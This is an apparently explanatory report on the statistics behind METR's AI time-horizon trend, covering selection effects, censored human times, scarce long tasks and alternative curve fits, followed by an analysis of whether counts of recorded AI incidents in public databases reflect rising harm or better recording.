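With 20 models every year, the best one's horizon would look almost twice as long as it really is. But the estimate would be too high by the same factor each year, so the whole trend line would move up and the doubling time would still be correct.

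The measured slope is too steep if the number of models released each year grows. Growth from 2 models a year to 20 adds 0.65 spurious doublings. If that growth takes three years and the true doubling time is seven months, the chart shows 5.79 doublings instead of 5.14, which makes the doubling time appear to be 6.2 months.

Such an increase is realistic, since the original chart had 13 models from six years, or about two a year, while METR's log lists at least 15 additions in 2025. The error size is also realistic, because METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 (170 to 729 minutes) implies a standard deviation of about half a doubling.

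Even so, the true effect is probably smaller. Models released in the same year aren't equally capable, and a clearly better one would score highest without luck. METR's intervals also include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and competing models attempt the same tasks, so some of the error shifts all their scores together. The effect also falls far short of explaining the whole change. To shorten the doubling time from seven months to 4.3 over three years in this way, METR would have to be testing hundreds of billions of models a year by the end.

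Growing errors have a similar effect even if the number of models stays the same. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings. If the standard deviation grows from 0.5 to 0.9 doublings while five equally capable models compete each year, luck raises the highest estimate by almost half a doubling more than before.

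A lucky record can also keep later models off the chart. Suppose a model's true horizon is 60 minutes, but METR measures it at 85. If a later model has a true horizon of 75 minutes and METR measures it correctly, it won't count as a record, even though it is better. Analysts can avoid both problems by plotting every model, or by retesting each record-holder on new tasks and using only the second result.

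Having more models can also raise the true frontier, because the best of 20 different models is usually better than the best of two. This can happen even if the typical model hasn't improved.

### Models missing from the chart

METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. It has limited capacity, and each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. It prioritizes models whose results will help assess the risks of autonomous AI, but sometimes tests one for research or out of curiosity. METR publishes an estimate once it trusts the number and the model is public. Recent models that METR listed as having no estimate include Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

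For version 1.1, METR skipped some old models because they were no longer available or would have needed major changes to the software that connects them to tools. It skipped others because they were far behind the frontier when released and so were unlikely to affect the trend. Leaving out those weaker models is sensible for a chart that tracks the frontier.

Leaving out the best model is more serious, particularly at the end of the trend line. In the first section's example, the best models from five successive years have horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 minutes. If nobody tests the 16-minute model and one with a horizon of 11 minutes takes its place, the fitted doubling time rises from 12 months to just over 13, so leaving the best models untested can hide an acceleration.

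The choice of dates also affects the trend, which will look too steep if a chart dates old models by public release and new ones by early access. The last model on the version 1.1 chart, added in May 2026, is an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to the preview in April, and released a model of the same class for general use on 9 June, as it announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. At 131 days per doubling, the time horizon grows by almost half a doubling in those two months.

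If the delay between early access and release grows, progress looks slower than it is, whereas a constant delay shifts every point equally and leaves the doubling time unchanged. Suppose companies' best internal models double their horizons every seven months, but the wait before release grows from one month to seven over three years. The public models would then show only 30 months of progress in 36 months, and their doubling time would appear to be 8.4 months. METR's chart covers public models, so it can't show whether the delay has changed.

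### Four curves through the same points

Even with every model on the chart, the data might not show whether growth is accelerating. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026), the reanalysis mentioned in the first section, fits all the task results from version 1.1 together. It uses item response theory, a method behind many school exams that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the students at the same time. It then tries four shapes for the growth of ability: a straight line, which means the time horizon doubles at a steady rate; a quadratic, which means it doubles ever faster; a power law, which can bend either way; and a saturating curve, which levels off.

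All four fit about equally well, but their forecasts differ:

| Shape | Horizon of one working month | Horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The first three differ by ten months on the nearer threshold and by more than two and a half years on the further one. The straight line has a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. Moss warns that all his intervals are too narrow because he treated the human times as exact.

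A METR researcher replied that data going back to GPT-2 should favour the straight line or a slightly upward-bending power law. Moss added the older models and found that the four shapes still fit about equally well, though the models before Claude 3.5 Sonnet produce a kink that no single smooth curve fits well. He thinks it is probably better to leave them out, which is defensible but also changes the trend's starting date.

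Moss's power law allowed for a downward bend, but the data didn't support one. He also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, but the data didn't constrain that date.

### Errors that leave the slope alone

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, but it does change when the line reaches a given horizon. If every horizon were ten times too long, the correct dates would be 3.3 doublings later, or 14 months at 4.3 months per doubling. ErnestScribbler, who found the doubling time stable, estimates that a systematic error in human times could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

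Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same software issues, so METR's time horizon depends heavily on which people it times. They also found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, which are more like ordinary work, but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks.

Moss's second criticism, that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, is also about the level. It changes his forecasts by little more than a year, and it may be wrong. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models. He suspects the results differ because Moss's model includes tasks whose human times are only estimated, which adds noise.

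METR's researchers have published short descriptions of many of their tasks, and critics argue that a company could raise its score by training on similar ones, perhaps without meaning to. Few of the tasks take between one and four hours, so one or two extra successes in that range would noticeably raise the horizon. If companies had always trained on similar tasks to the same extent, the trend line's level would be wrong but its slope would not. But if they do it more now than in 2023, the line overstates how fast the horizon is growing on other work.

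There is some reason to think the choice of models bends the trend. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. But defenders of the chart point to six years of steady growth and to similar trends in other datasets, which training on METR's tasks can't easily explain. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels.

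Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared figures from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons he extrapolated from METR's chart using a broader index of AI capability. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Gaps this large are a strong reason not to read METR's horizons as the length of job an AI can do in a real company, but they concern only the level of the horizons, not the trend.

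Naam cites OpenAI's internal horizon as evidence on the slope, because it grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Four months is about one doubling at METR's recent rate, so this comparison is far less certain than one over several years. OpenAI's staff may also have given harder work to better models, which would make the internal horizon grow more slowly than the models' abilities did.

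## What do failed human attempts and scarce long tasks do to time horizons?

Leaving out failed human attempts probably makes METR's time horizons too short, but it hardly changes their doubling time. The scarcity of long tasks matters more when looking for a recent acceleration, because it mainly affects estimates for the newest models. Estimates of the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, range from about 5 to 12 hours depending on how the same test results are analyzed.

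### When people give up

Typically about four people attempt each of METR's tasks. METR calculates a task's length from the successful attempts only, ignoring failed ones however long they lasted. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had to use an expert's estimate of the length for 29% of the tasks in version 1.1.

Someone who stops after 8 hours without a solution has shown that the task would take them more than 8 hours, so the time is roughly right-censored. Suppose three people finish a task in 2, 3 and 4 hours, and two others stop at 8. The mean of the successes is 3 hours (2.9 for the geometric mean that METR uses). If the hazard of finishing is constant, the usual estimate divides all the hours worked by the number of people who finished:

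estimated mean time = (2 + 3 + 4 + 8 + 8) / 3 = 25 / 3 = 8.3 hours

This is nearly three times as long, partly because the exponential distribution has a long tail. Its median is only 5.8 hours. A lognormal distribution, which METR has used to study the noise in its human times, gives a geometric mean of about 5.4 hours. The Kaplan–Meier median is 4 hours, because three of the five had finished by then. All of these estimates are longer than 2.9 hours, but how much longer depends on the method.

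Giving up also differs from ordinary censoring, which has to be unrelated to the time remaining. People often stop because they are stuck, and someone stuck at 8 hours probably needs more time to finish than someone still making progress. Some would never finish, in which case the task has no mean completion time. Others may stop out of boredom just before the end. If both people in the example were about to finish when they stopped, the geometric mean would be 4.3 hours. Still others hand in a wrong answer believing it is right, and fixing the mistake might have taken five minutes or another day.

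*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* says METR has played down its data on how often people succeed because the contractors had weak incentives to finish long tasks. The post argues for using the data anyway and comparing AI models with the human success rate instead of a fixed 50%. In its example, only 60% of people finished a 2.9-hour task, so a model that succeeds half the time is almost as reliable as they are. METR's scale shows only that the model has a 50% chance of success at that task length. The post's own measure suggests that models will match human reliability in roughly 2026–27, with substantial uncertainty.

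### The reanalysis of 29 November

METR's standard analysis treats each task's human time as exactly known. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis changes only this assumption and carries the uncertainty through to the horizons and doubling times. It allows for failed attempts, averages based on very few people, and tasks where nobody succeeded and METR used a rough estimate.

Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

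The doubling time is stable because every model's horizon rises by a similar amount, between 28% and 47%, and even a 47% increase is only about half a doubling. If the oldest model had the smallest increase and the newest had the largest, the trend would gain only 0.2 doublings. The horizon doubled about seven and a half times between the first GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, and Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, so the extra 0.2 doublings would shorten the doubling time by less than 3%.

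If people fail mostly on long tasks, leaving out their failed attempts makes time horizons appear to grow more slowly than they do. Few professionals fail a five-minute task, so METR's time estimates for short tasks are about right, but its estimates for long tasks are too low. Suppose the estimate for 10-minute tasks is accurate, but tasks listed at 5 hours would be listed at 7.5 hours if failures were counted. A horizon that appears to grow from 10 minutes to 5 hours in 30 months seems to double every 6.1 months, but it actually doubles every 5.5 months. The omission could exaggerate growth only if people failed more often on short tasks than on long ones.

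ErnestScribbler could not test for another bias: stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks. This would compress the scale in the same way, because experts finish a hard task faster than the people who did the easy tasks would have. METR notes that the contractors attempting software tasks have more experience than those attempting machine-learning or cybersecurity tasks. If the people timed on the hardest tasks were twice as fast as those timed on the easiest, correcting for this would add one doubling between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 and shorten the doubling time by about 12%, a larger effect than that of any variation in the reanalysis. Testing for this bias would require knowing who attempted which task, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data.

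### Running out of long tasks

Only 5 of the 228 tasks in version 1.1 take 16 hours or more, and none takes over 30. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it could say only that the model's time horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

Repeating the same few tasks adds little information. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of all sets of repeated attempts had the same result every time, compared with the 60% expected if attempts were independent. Five tasks with six attempts each are therefore closer to five observations than to thirty. A model that can solve half of all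 such tasks has about a 19% chance of solving at least four out of five chosen at random.

Plotting a horizon of "at least 16 hours" as exactly 16 hours can make progress look slower than it was. Suppose seven models come out a year apart and their true horizons are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours, but the tasks can't measure anything above 16. If an analyst plots the last two models at 16 hours, the fitted doubling time is almost 17 months instead of 12. Each further model plotted at 16 hours makes the fitted doubling time longer still.

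Leaving out models at the ceiling would also bias the trend line. Among models with true horizons near 16 hours, those with lucky results would exceed the limit and be excluded, leaving the ones with unlucky results. The remaining points would be too low on average, again at the recent end of the line.

A *censored regression* keeps these models but uses only what the analyst knows about them. A measured horizon pulls the line towards itself in the usual way. For a model with only a lower bound, the regression uses the probability that its horizon exceeds the bound:

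probability = Φ((α + β × release date − log(bound)) / σ)

α and β are the line's intercept and slope, σ is the typical scatter of models around the line, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. If the line passes far above the bound, the probability is close to 1 and the point barely affects the fit, but a line below the bound makes the probability small, so the fit moves up. With the seven models, the line through the first five passes above 16 hours for the last two, so the regression gives the correct 12 months.

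The bound for Mythos Preview is less certain than this. Its interval starts at 8.5 hours, and if the uncertainty is roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale, there is about one chance in four that the true horizon is below 16 hours. A regression that treats 16 hours as a firm minimum would understate the uncertainty. Fitting all the task results together, as *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* does, is better because a shortage of long tasks then produces a wide interval.

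The result of "at least 16 hours" is very little evidence about whether progress sped up in early 2026, because it is consistent with doubling times of both 131 and 89 days. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, a model released two months later would have a horizon of about 17 hours at the slower rate and about 19 hours at the faster one.

### Do the November tasks remove the limit?

The much longer tasks in METR's November update raise the longest time horizon the chart can measure, so strong models' results no longer have to cluster just below that limit. But these tasks also make the chart depend more on estimated human times, which are less accurate than timed attempts.

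METR has checked its earlier estimates of task length for tasks that people later completed, and about 80% were within a factor of four of the true length. Errors that differ from task to task partly cancel out, but if METR's staff consistently guess twice the true length for the new tasks, the strongest models' time horizons will look twice as long as they are. At the latest rate, that is 3.6 months of apparent progress. If the staff consistently guess half the true length, the chart will understate progress by the same amount.

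Even accurate human times might not measure difficulty for AI on an even scale. Nguyen and Fithian warn that this difficulty may not keep rising steadily with human time beyond 30 hours. If it stayed flat over some range, as they found between 2 and 30 minutes, the trend would show a burst of progress, and if it rose steeply, the trend would show a slowdown. The longer tasks remove the hard limit, but a bend in the newest part of the line could still come from the tasks rather than from a change in AI progress.

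### How much the newest horizons depend on the analysis

METR's sensitivity study of March 2026 followed the discovery of the modelling mistake described in the first section. Until 3 March, the software penalized steep curves, a technique called *regularization*, which made every model's success curve too shallow. Flattening a curve pivots it around the middle of the data, so the point where it crosses 50% moves away from the middle. This moved the crossing to longer tasks for strong models and to shorter tasks for weak ones, which made the trend too steep.

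Failures on very easy tasks have a similar effect. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on these tasks, so a few failures flatten it. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. In a January note, METR (2026) explains that the curve has only two parameters and can't fit its top and bottom separately. Improvement on tasks that a model usually fails can therefore lower its 80% horizon.

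The table shows how much several such choices matter for Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon when METR did the study.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 11 h 59 min |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | About 10–11 h |
| No failures on tasks under 15 minutes | About 9 h |
| Same slope for every model | About 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
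| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks and noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

The cap tests whether a few wildly overestimated tasks explain the long horizons. It lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10–15% and affected older models less. Some horizons remained above 8 hours, so gross overestimates can't be the main explanation.

Noise in the task lengths could matter more. METR found that 80% of individual successful attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. The tasks at the top of a noisy list are probably there partly because someone overestimated them, much as a record-holding model has probably had good luck. To estimate the effect, METR deliberately added more noise, measured how the horizon responded, and ran the relationship backwards:

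noise-free horizon = observed horizon × e^(−β)

Here β is the increase in the logarithm of the horizon when the variance of the noise doubles. For Opus 4.6, doubling the variance raised the horizon by about 56%, so by rough extrapolation, removing the existing noise would lower the horizon by 36%. Adding the same amount of noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon, and METR can't rule out a true reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%.

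The correction matters for the trend because noise made little difference to the estimates for models before Opus 4.5. Cotra gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of about five hours and notes that Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later. A rise from 5 hours to 12 in that time means a doubling every two months, but the corrected figure of 7.6 hours means a doubling about every four months, which is no faster than the trend since 2023. The comparison is rough because the correction might also lower Opus 4.5's figure, but it shows that the latest jump is weak evidence of a faster trend.

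Opus 4.6's time horizon drops by 40% when METR leaves out the 34 of its 228 tasks that it has published. Leaving them out usually changes a model's horizon by only 5–10%. Almost all of the drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning tasks. Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic said that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. METR suspects that the drop simply reflects how much a few tasks can affect a model's horizon.

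All the figures in the table fall within Opus 4.6's published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though the last only barely does. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these choices of method.

Most of these changes lower the newest horizons, but accounting for failed human attempts, which the study did not do, would raise them. Raising the noise-corrected 7 hours 38 minutes by 28–47% gives about 10 to 11 hours, close to METR's published figure. The two corrections overlap, so multiplying them gives only a rough estimate. Applying only one will probably move the newest points too far.

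### Treating a failure as a death

Survival analysis can also describe the AI model's side of the test. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an AI agent might have a constant hazard of failure for each minute that a task would take a person. Success on a task then means surviving to its end. If H is the 50% horizon, the chance of surviving a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/H)

An agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed on half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

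Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible version, the Weibull curve, to METR's data, and METR included it in the March study:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/H)^k)

If k is 1, the hazard is constant. If k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so a four-hour task is less likely to end in failure than a run of four one-hour tasks.

METR's results don't fit a constant hazard well. A constant hazard would make the 50% horizon 3.1 times the 80% horizon, but the usual ratio is about five, which corresponds to a Weibull k of 0.7. METR's Weibull figures for Opus 4.6 imply a k of about 0.5 before the noise correction and about 0.7 after it, so some of the apparent fall in the hazard may come from errors in the task lengths.

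A mix of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard appear to fall even if agents don't become steadier as they work. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour and the other half a constant hazard of 1 per hour. The agent would succeed on 64% of one-hour tasks, 48% of two-hour tasks and 34% of four-hour tasks. Its chance of surviving another hour seems to rise from 64% in the first hour to 75% in the second and an average of 85% in the third and fourth, only because a growing share of the surviving runs are on easy tasks. GPT-5's results fit this explanation, since they mix tasks it always passes with tasks it always fails.

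The two explanations are hard to separate because the test results show only whether an agent went wrong before the end of the task, not when. If the agent succeeded, its "death" would have come at some unknown point after the end. Recording the step at which each failed attempt first went off course would provide the missing times for the failures.

METR's logistic curve and the Weibull give similar results within the range of the data. The Weibull gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 11 hours instead of 12, and it predicts results on unseen tasks about as well. The curves differ more at high reliability and on tasks longer than any in version 1.1. The table assumes a 12-hour horizon for all three curves, and its logistic column also matches METR's 80% horizon for Opus 4.6, about 70 minutes.

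| | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.5 | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 3 h 52 min | 1 h 15 min | 1 h 10 min |
| 90% horizon | 1 h 49 min | 17 min | 18 min |
| 99% horizon | 10 min | 9 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Success on a 48-hour task | 6% | 25% | 31% |

The 99% row is not reliable enough to take literally. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

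If k is the same for every model, horizons at all reliability levels double at the same rate. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% and expects the same at higher levels, but the 80% trend is a weak test of this. If k rose from 0.5 to 0.7 over several years, the 99% horizon would grow by three and a half more doublings than the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon would grow by less than one extra doubling, which would be easy to miss in measurements this noisy.

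## Are AI incidents rising, or are more being recorded?

Both are probably happening. The number of recorded AI incidents rose by more than half in 2024 and again in 2025. Total harm has probably grown, because far more people now use AI. But more news coverage and wider searching could account for much of the recorded rise, and harm per use may well have fallen.

The best-known figures come from the AI Incident Database. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* reported a record 233 incidents for 2024, 56.4% more than the year before, which implies about 149 for 2023. A year later, Stanford HAI reported 362 for 2025, another rise of 55%. The OECD's monitor has much higher totals, with a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026.

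Stanford HAI correctly concludes that reported incidents are increasing sharply in both databases. The OECD's *AI Incidents* makes the stronger claim that incidents themselves become more common as AI use grows. That may also be true, but counts of reported incidents can't establish it.

### What counts as one incident?

The AI Incident Database includes any alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system. Contributors submit articles, mostly from the news, and human editors group those about the same event into one incident, so a widely reported event counts only once. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 incidents with between 1 and 58 reports each.

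Editors often have to decide whether related events count as one incident or several, as *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, is a single entry. Some Tesla crashes have their own entries, while another entry covers an investigation into more than a dozen fatal accidents. The editors have also proposed filing repeats of a known incident as "variants" if they involve the same system, the same cause and similar harm. The number of entries is therefore closer to the number of distinct stories than to the number of people harmed.

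The OECD's monitor is automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and clusters those about the same event. A small language model discards AI-related events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and "hazards", which plausibly could (not the survival-analysis sense of the word). The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. Another model compares the event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor to determine whether to merge them.

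The monitor adds new articles to an event for only four days. Later articles about the same event are likely to become a separate incident, and newspapers often return to a story months later to report a new lawsuit or write a trend piece. By mid-2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, compared with 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database.

A third collection, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), resembles the AI Incident Database. The public submits cases, mainly from news and trade media, and editors review them. It covers controversies as well as incidents, so its totals aren't comparable with those of the other collections. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) uses data from the AI Incident Database, although its title resembles AIAAIC's name.

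Mengesha and colleagues show how much the merging rules can affect incident counts. They searched the OECD's monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Many were duplicates or "composite narratives", articles about a general pattern rather than one event. After they removed these, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

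The same search of the AI Incident Database gave 2 matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Only six of the 12 were cases of individual people. Three were safety tests and three were composite narratives, including one based on OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. Counting people instead of matches raised the 2025 total to between 10,014 and 110,025, compared with two in 2024.

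### Six filters between a harm and a count

A harm has to pass six filters before it becomes an entry in a database, as Mengesha and colleagues describe. If each filter passes a certain share of the cases that reach it, then

recorded incidents = harms × detection × attribution × recording × disclosure × capture × scope

In the made-up example below, 10,000 harms happen every year. In the second year, three of the filters pass 20% more cases and the other three stay the same.

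| Filter | What has to happen | Passed, year 1 | Cases left | Passed, year 2 | Cases left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the harm | 50% | 5,000 | 60% | 6,000 |
| Attribution | Someone recognises AI's part in it | 40% | 2,000 | 48% | 2,880 |
| Recording | A record exists and survives | 80% | 1,600 | 80% | 2,304 |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | 25% | 400 | 30% | 691 |
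| Capture | The database picks up the report | 50% | 200 | 50% | 346 |
| Scope | The case fits the database's definition | 50% | 100 | 50% | 173 |

If three of the six filters each pass 20% more cases, the count rises by 73% (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.728) with no change in the amount of harm. If all six had each passed just 7.6% more cases in 2025 than in 2024, that alone would have produced the year's 55% rise. To produce the whole rise since 2023, each filter would have had to pass 16% more cases in 2025 than in 2023.

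Gains of this size are plausible because one cause can affect several filters at once. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, more people knew enough about chatbots to recognise when one had contributed to a harm, and more journalists wanted to write about such cases. But no filter can pass more than 100% of cases, so better recording can't keep increasing the number of recorded incidents indefinitely.

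The filters also let some kinds of harm through far more easily than others. Mengesha and colleagues contrast an American chatbot whose shocking answer goes viral with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. The chatbot's answer will probably reach a database, while the harm from the credit model may never even be given a name. A change in the mix of harms can therefore also raise the count. Suppose a database records 10% of one kind of harm and 1% of another. If the first kind grows from 100 to 200 out of 1,000 harms, the count rises from 19 to 28, even though the total number of harms and the recording rates stay the same.

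### Who does the recording

Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, accepts that the rise partly reflects greater media scrutiny of AI (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024), published on the database's blog, found that robots featured prominently in reports from 2015 to 2018 and much less afterwards, as coverage turned to subjects such as predictive policing. It attributes this to a change in journalists' focus.

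Even a widely reported incident enters the database only if someone submits it. Richards and colleagues found that very few incidents in the news are added, and that almost all of those come from English-language media. A handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most contributors had submitted one. The most prolific were current or former editors, one of whom described stopping the search for more articles when new ones added nothing interesting or there was no time left. Several entries concern ShotSpotter, a system that American police use to locate gunfire, and Richards and colleagues suspect that this partly reflects what a small team of editors chose to submit.

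Paeth and colleagues thanked 96 named submitters in 2024. By mid-2026 there were 123, and they had made 84% of all submissions. The extra 27 people could add many incidents or hardly any, depending on whether any of them is prolific.

The whole collection held just over 750 incidents around August 2024, 962 in March 2025 and 1,460 around May 2026. Editors therefore added roughly 30 incidents a month in the first period and 34 in the second, an increase of just over a tenth. The yearly count, which is based on when incidents happened, rose much faster, by 55% between 2024 and 2025. Perhaps more of the earlier additions were old incidents and editors later spent more of their time on current ones, which would steepen the yearly trend without any change in harm. But the dates are approximate, and incidents may also have become more frequent late in 2024, so this evidence is weak.

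### Which jumps coincide with changes in recording?

The AI Incident Database opened in 2020, but Stanford HAI's chart of its data begins in 2012. Contributors had to find the early incidents years later, so the chart probably starts low partly because some incidents were never added.

The low intake in 2022 is a clearer case. Chen and colleagues attribute it to limited data collection rather than a real decline in incidents. Growth rates that start in 2022 are therefore suspect, including Booth's finding that reports of malicious use have risen eightfold since then. If the database missed a quarter of that year's malicious cases, the true increase would be sixfold. Editors keep adding incidents to past years, so they may have filled some of the gap since.

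Such back-filling usually makes recent growth look too small, so it can't explain the rise from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025. Stanford HAI gave the same 2024 figure in both reports, a year apart. If the second report reused the old figure, late entries for both years had about the same time to be added, and the comparison is fair in this respect. If the second report updated the count and found no change, late entries for 2025 had a year less to be added, and that year's total will probably rise further.

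In November 2024, the OECD began classifying events with language models instead of older machine-learning software. It is re-annotating its older entries with the new method, but until it finishes, a jump around that date could come entirely from the change in software. The monitor's first phase began only in 2023, so the earlier part of its curve, back to 2020, also comes from searching old news.

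The new software can't explain the record high of 435 incidents in January 2026, which came 14 months after the switch. But January was also the month of the Grok scandal, which followed a late December update that let users of xAI's chatbot sexualise pictures of real women and children. Over the following weeks, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot and the British media regulator opened an investigation. With a four-day limit on merging articles, a story that runs for weeks can easily be counted as several incidents.

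The 2025 rise in the AI Incident Database is harder to match with a particular change. Some contributors use keyword alerts, language models and Google Translate to find cases in other languages, which must widen the search. Without knowing when contributors started using these tools, nobody can say how many of the additional incidents the tools account for.

### Dividing by use

In January, the OECD (2026) told a conference that incidents were increasing in number but had stayed a stable share of all the AI-related events in its monitor's news feed. This is good evidence that incident counts follow the volume of AI news. The share doesn't measure incidents per use, though, because AI news also includes product launches, investments and court rulings.

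In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to measure incidents relative to usage, which is closer to counting road deaths per mile driven. Their incident index averages four series: generative AI entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, disclosures from OpenAI, and disclosures from Anthropic. The company disclosures include account bans, which have their own problems. Their usage index averages the numbers of ChatGPT and Gemini users, messages sent to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that models process, and business spending on AI models, which gets double weight. Each series is set to 1 in 2023, where data exist.

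By 2025, the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so incidents per unit of use had fallen to about 20% of their 2023 level. Leaving out any one series gave results between 11% and 31%. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 combinations that Trout and colleagues tried, and the exception relied entirely on company disclosures, which have hardly any data for 2023.

How far the incident rate fell depends heavily on the measure of use. Generative AI entries in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled over these two years, while business spending on AI models grew 25-fold, so incidents per dollar fell by more than 90%. ChatGPT's weekly users grew about sixfold between January 2024 and December 2025, so dividing by users instead gives a fall of about two thirds. Neither is obviously the right denominator, since a person who lets an AI agent run all day creates more opportunities for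 harm than one who asks a chatbot for a recipe.

A more serious problem is that dividing by use doesn't correct for changes in the share of harms that get recorded. If that share fell to 20% of its 2023 level, the ratio would also fall to 20% of its 2023 level, even with no change in harm per use. Trout and colleagues point out that news attention can both raise and lower this share. Growing use makes AI more newsworthy, so journalists report more of its failures, and the count rises along with use even if AI is no more dangerous. But as AI becomes routine, each failure becomes less newsworthy. They suspect that the second effect is much stronger. If so, their ratio exaggerates how much safer AI has become.

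The database's editing rules also lower the ratio. If a chatbot makes the same mistake with 19 times as many people, the editors may still record only one entry, perhaps with a few variants. A count of distinct stories therefore can't grow as fast as use, even if each use is as risky as before. The number of volunteers didn't grow 19-fold either.

Mengesha and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their self-harm example by estimating both harm and exposure without relying on the news. OpenAI had published the share of weekly users whose conversations include signs of suicidal planning, and how often its models responded badly. They combined these figures with estimates of total chatbot use to calculate how many US conversations involved a request for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them.

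| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |
| Matches in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |

Chatbots became much safer per conversation, mainly because OpenAI's newer models responded better from August 2025, but the number of harmful conversations still rose by two thirds. This estimate assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, which is a big assumption for companion apps popular with teenagers. Allowing for rough margins of error, Mengesha and colleagues estimated a 59% probability that use rose while harm per use fell, and a 10% probability that harm per use rose. In the remaining 32% of their simulations, the trends were too flat to classify.

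In this case the database count grew about three and a half times as fast as the estimated harm, so the share of harms recorded seems to have risen. Trout and colleagues suspect the opposite for AI incidents in general. Chatbots and suicide were a major news story in 2025, with lawsuits from bereaved families, whereas ordinary chatbot errors were no longer news. The deaths that reporters write about may also have increased faster than harmful responses did. No single correction for media attention will work for every kind of incident.

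### Harms that the counts miss

Growing under-reporting can hide an acceleration in incidents. If the number of harmful incidents doubles in a year while the share recorded in the database falls by a quarter, the count rises by only 50%, close to the increase in 2025. Atherton warns against letting present harms become "part of the background noise", which would lead to such a decline in reporting.

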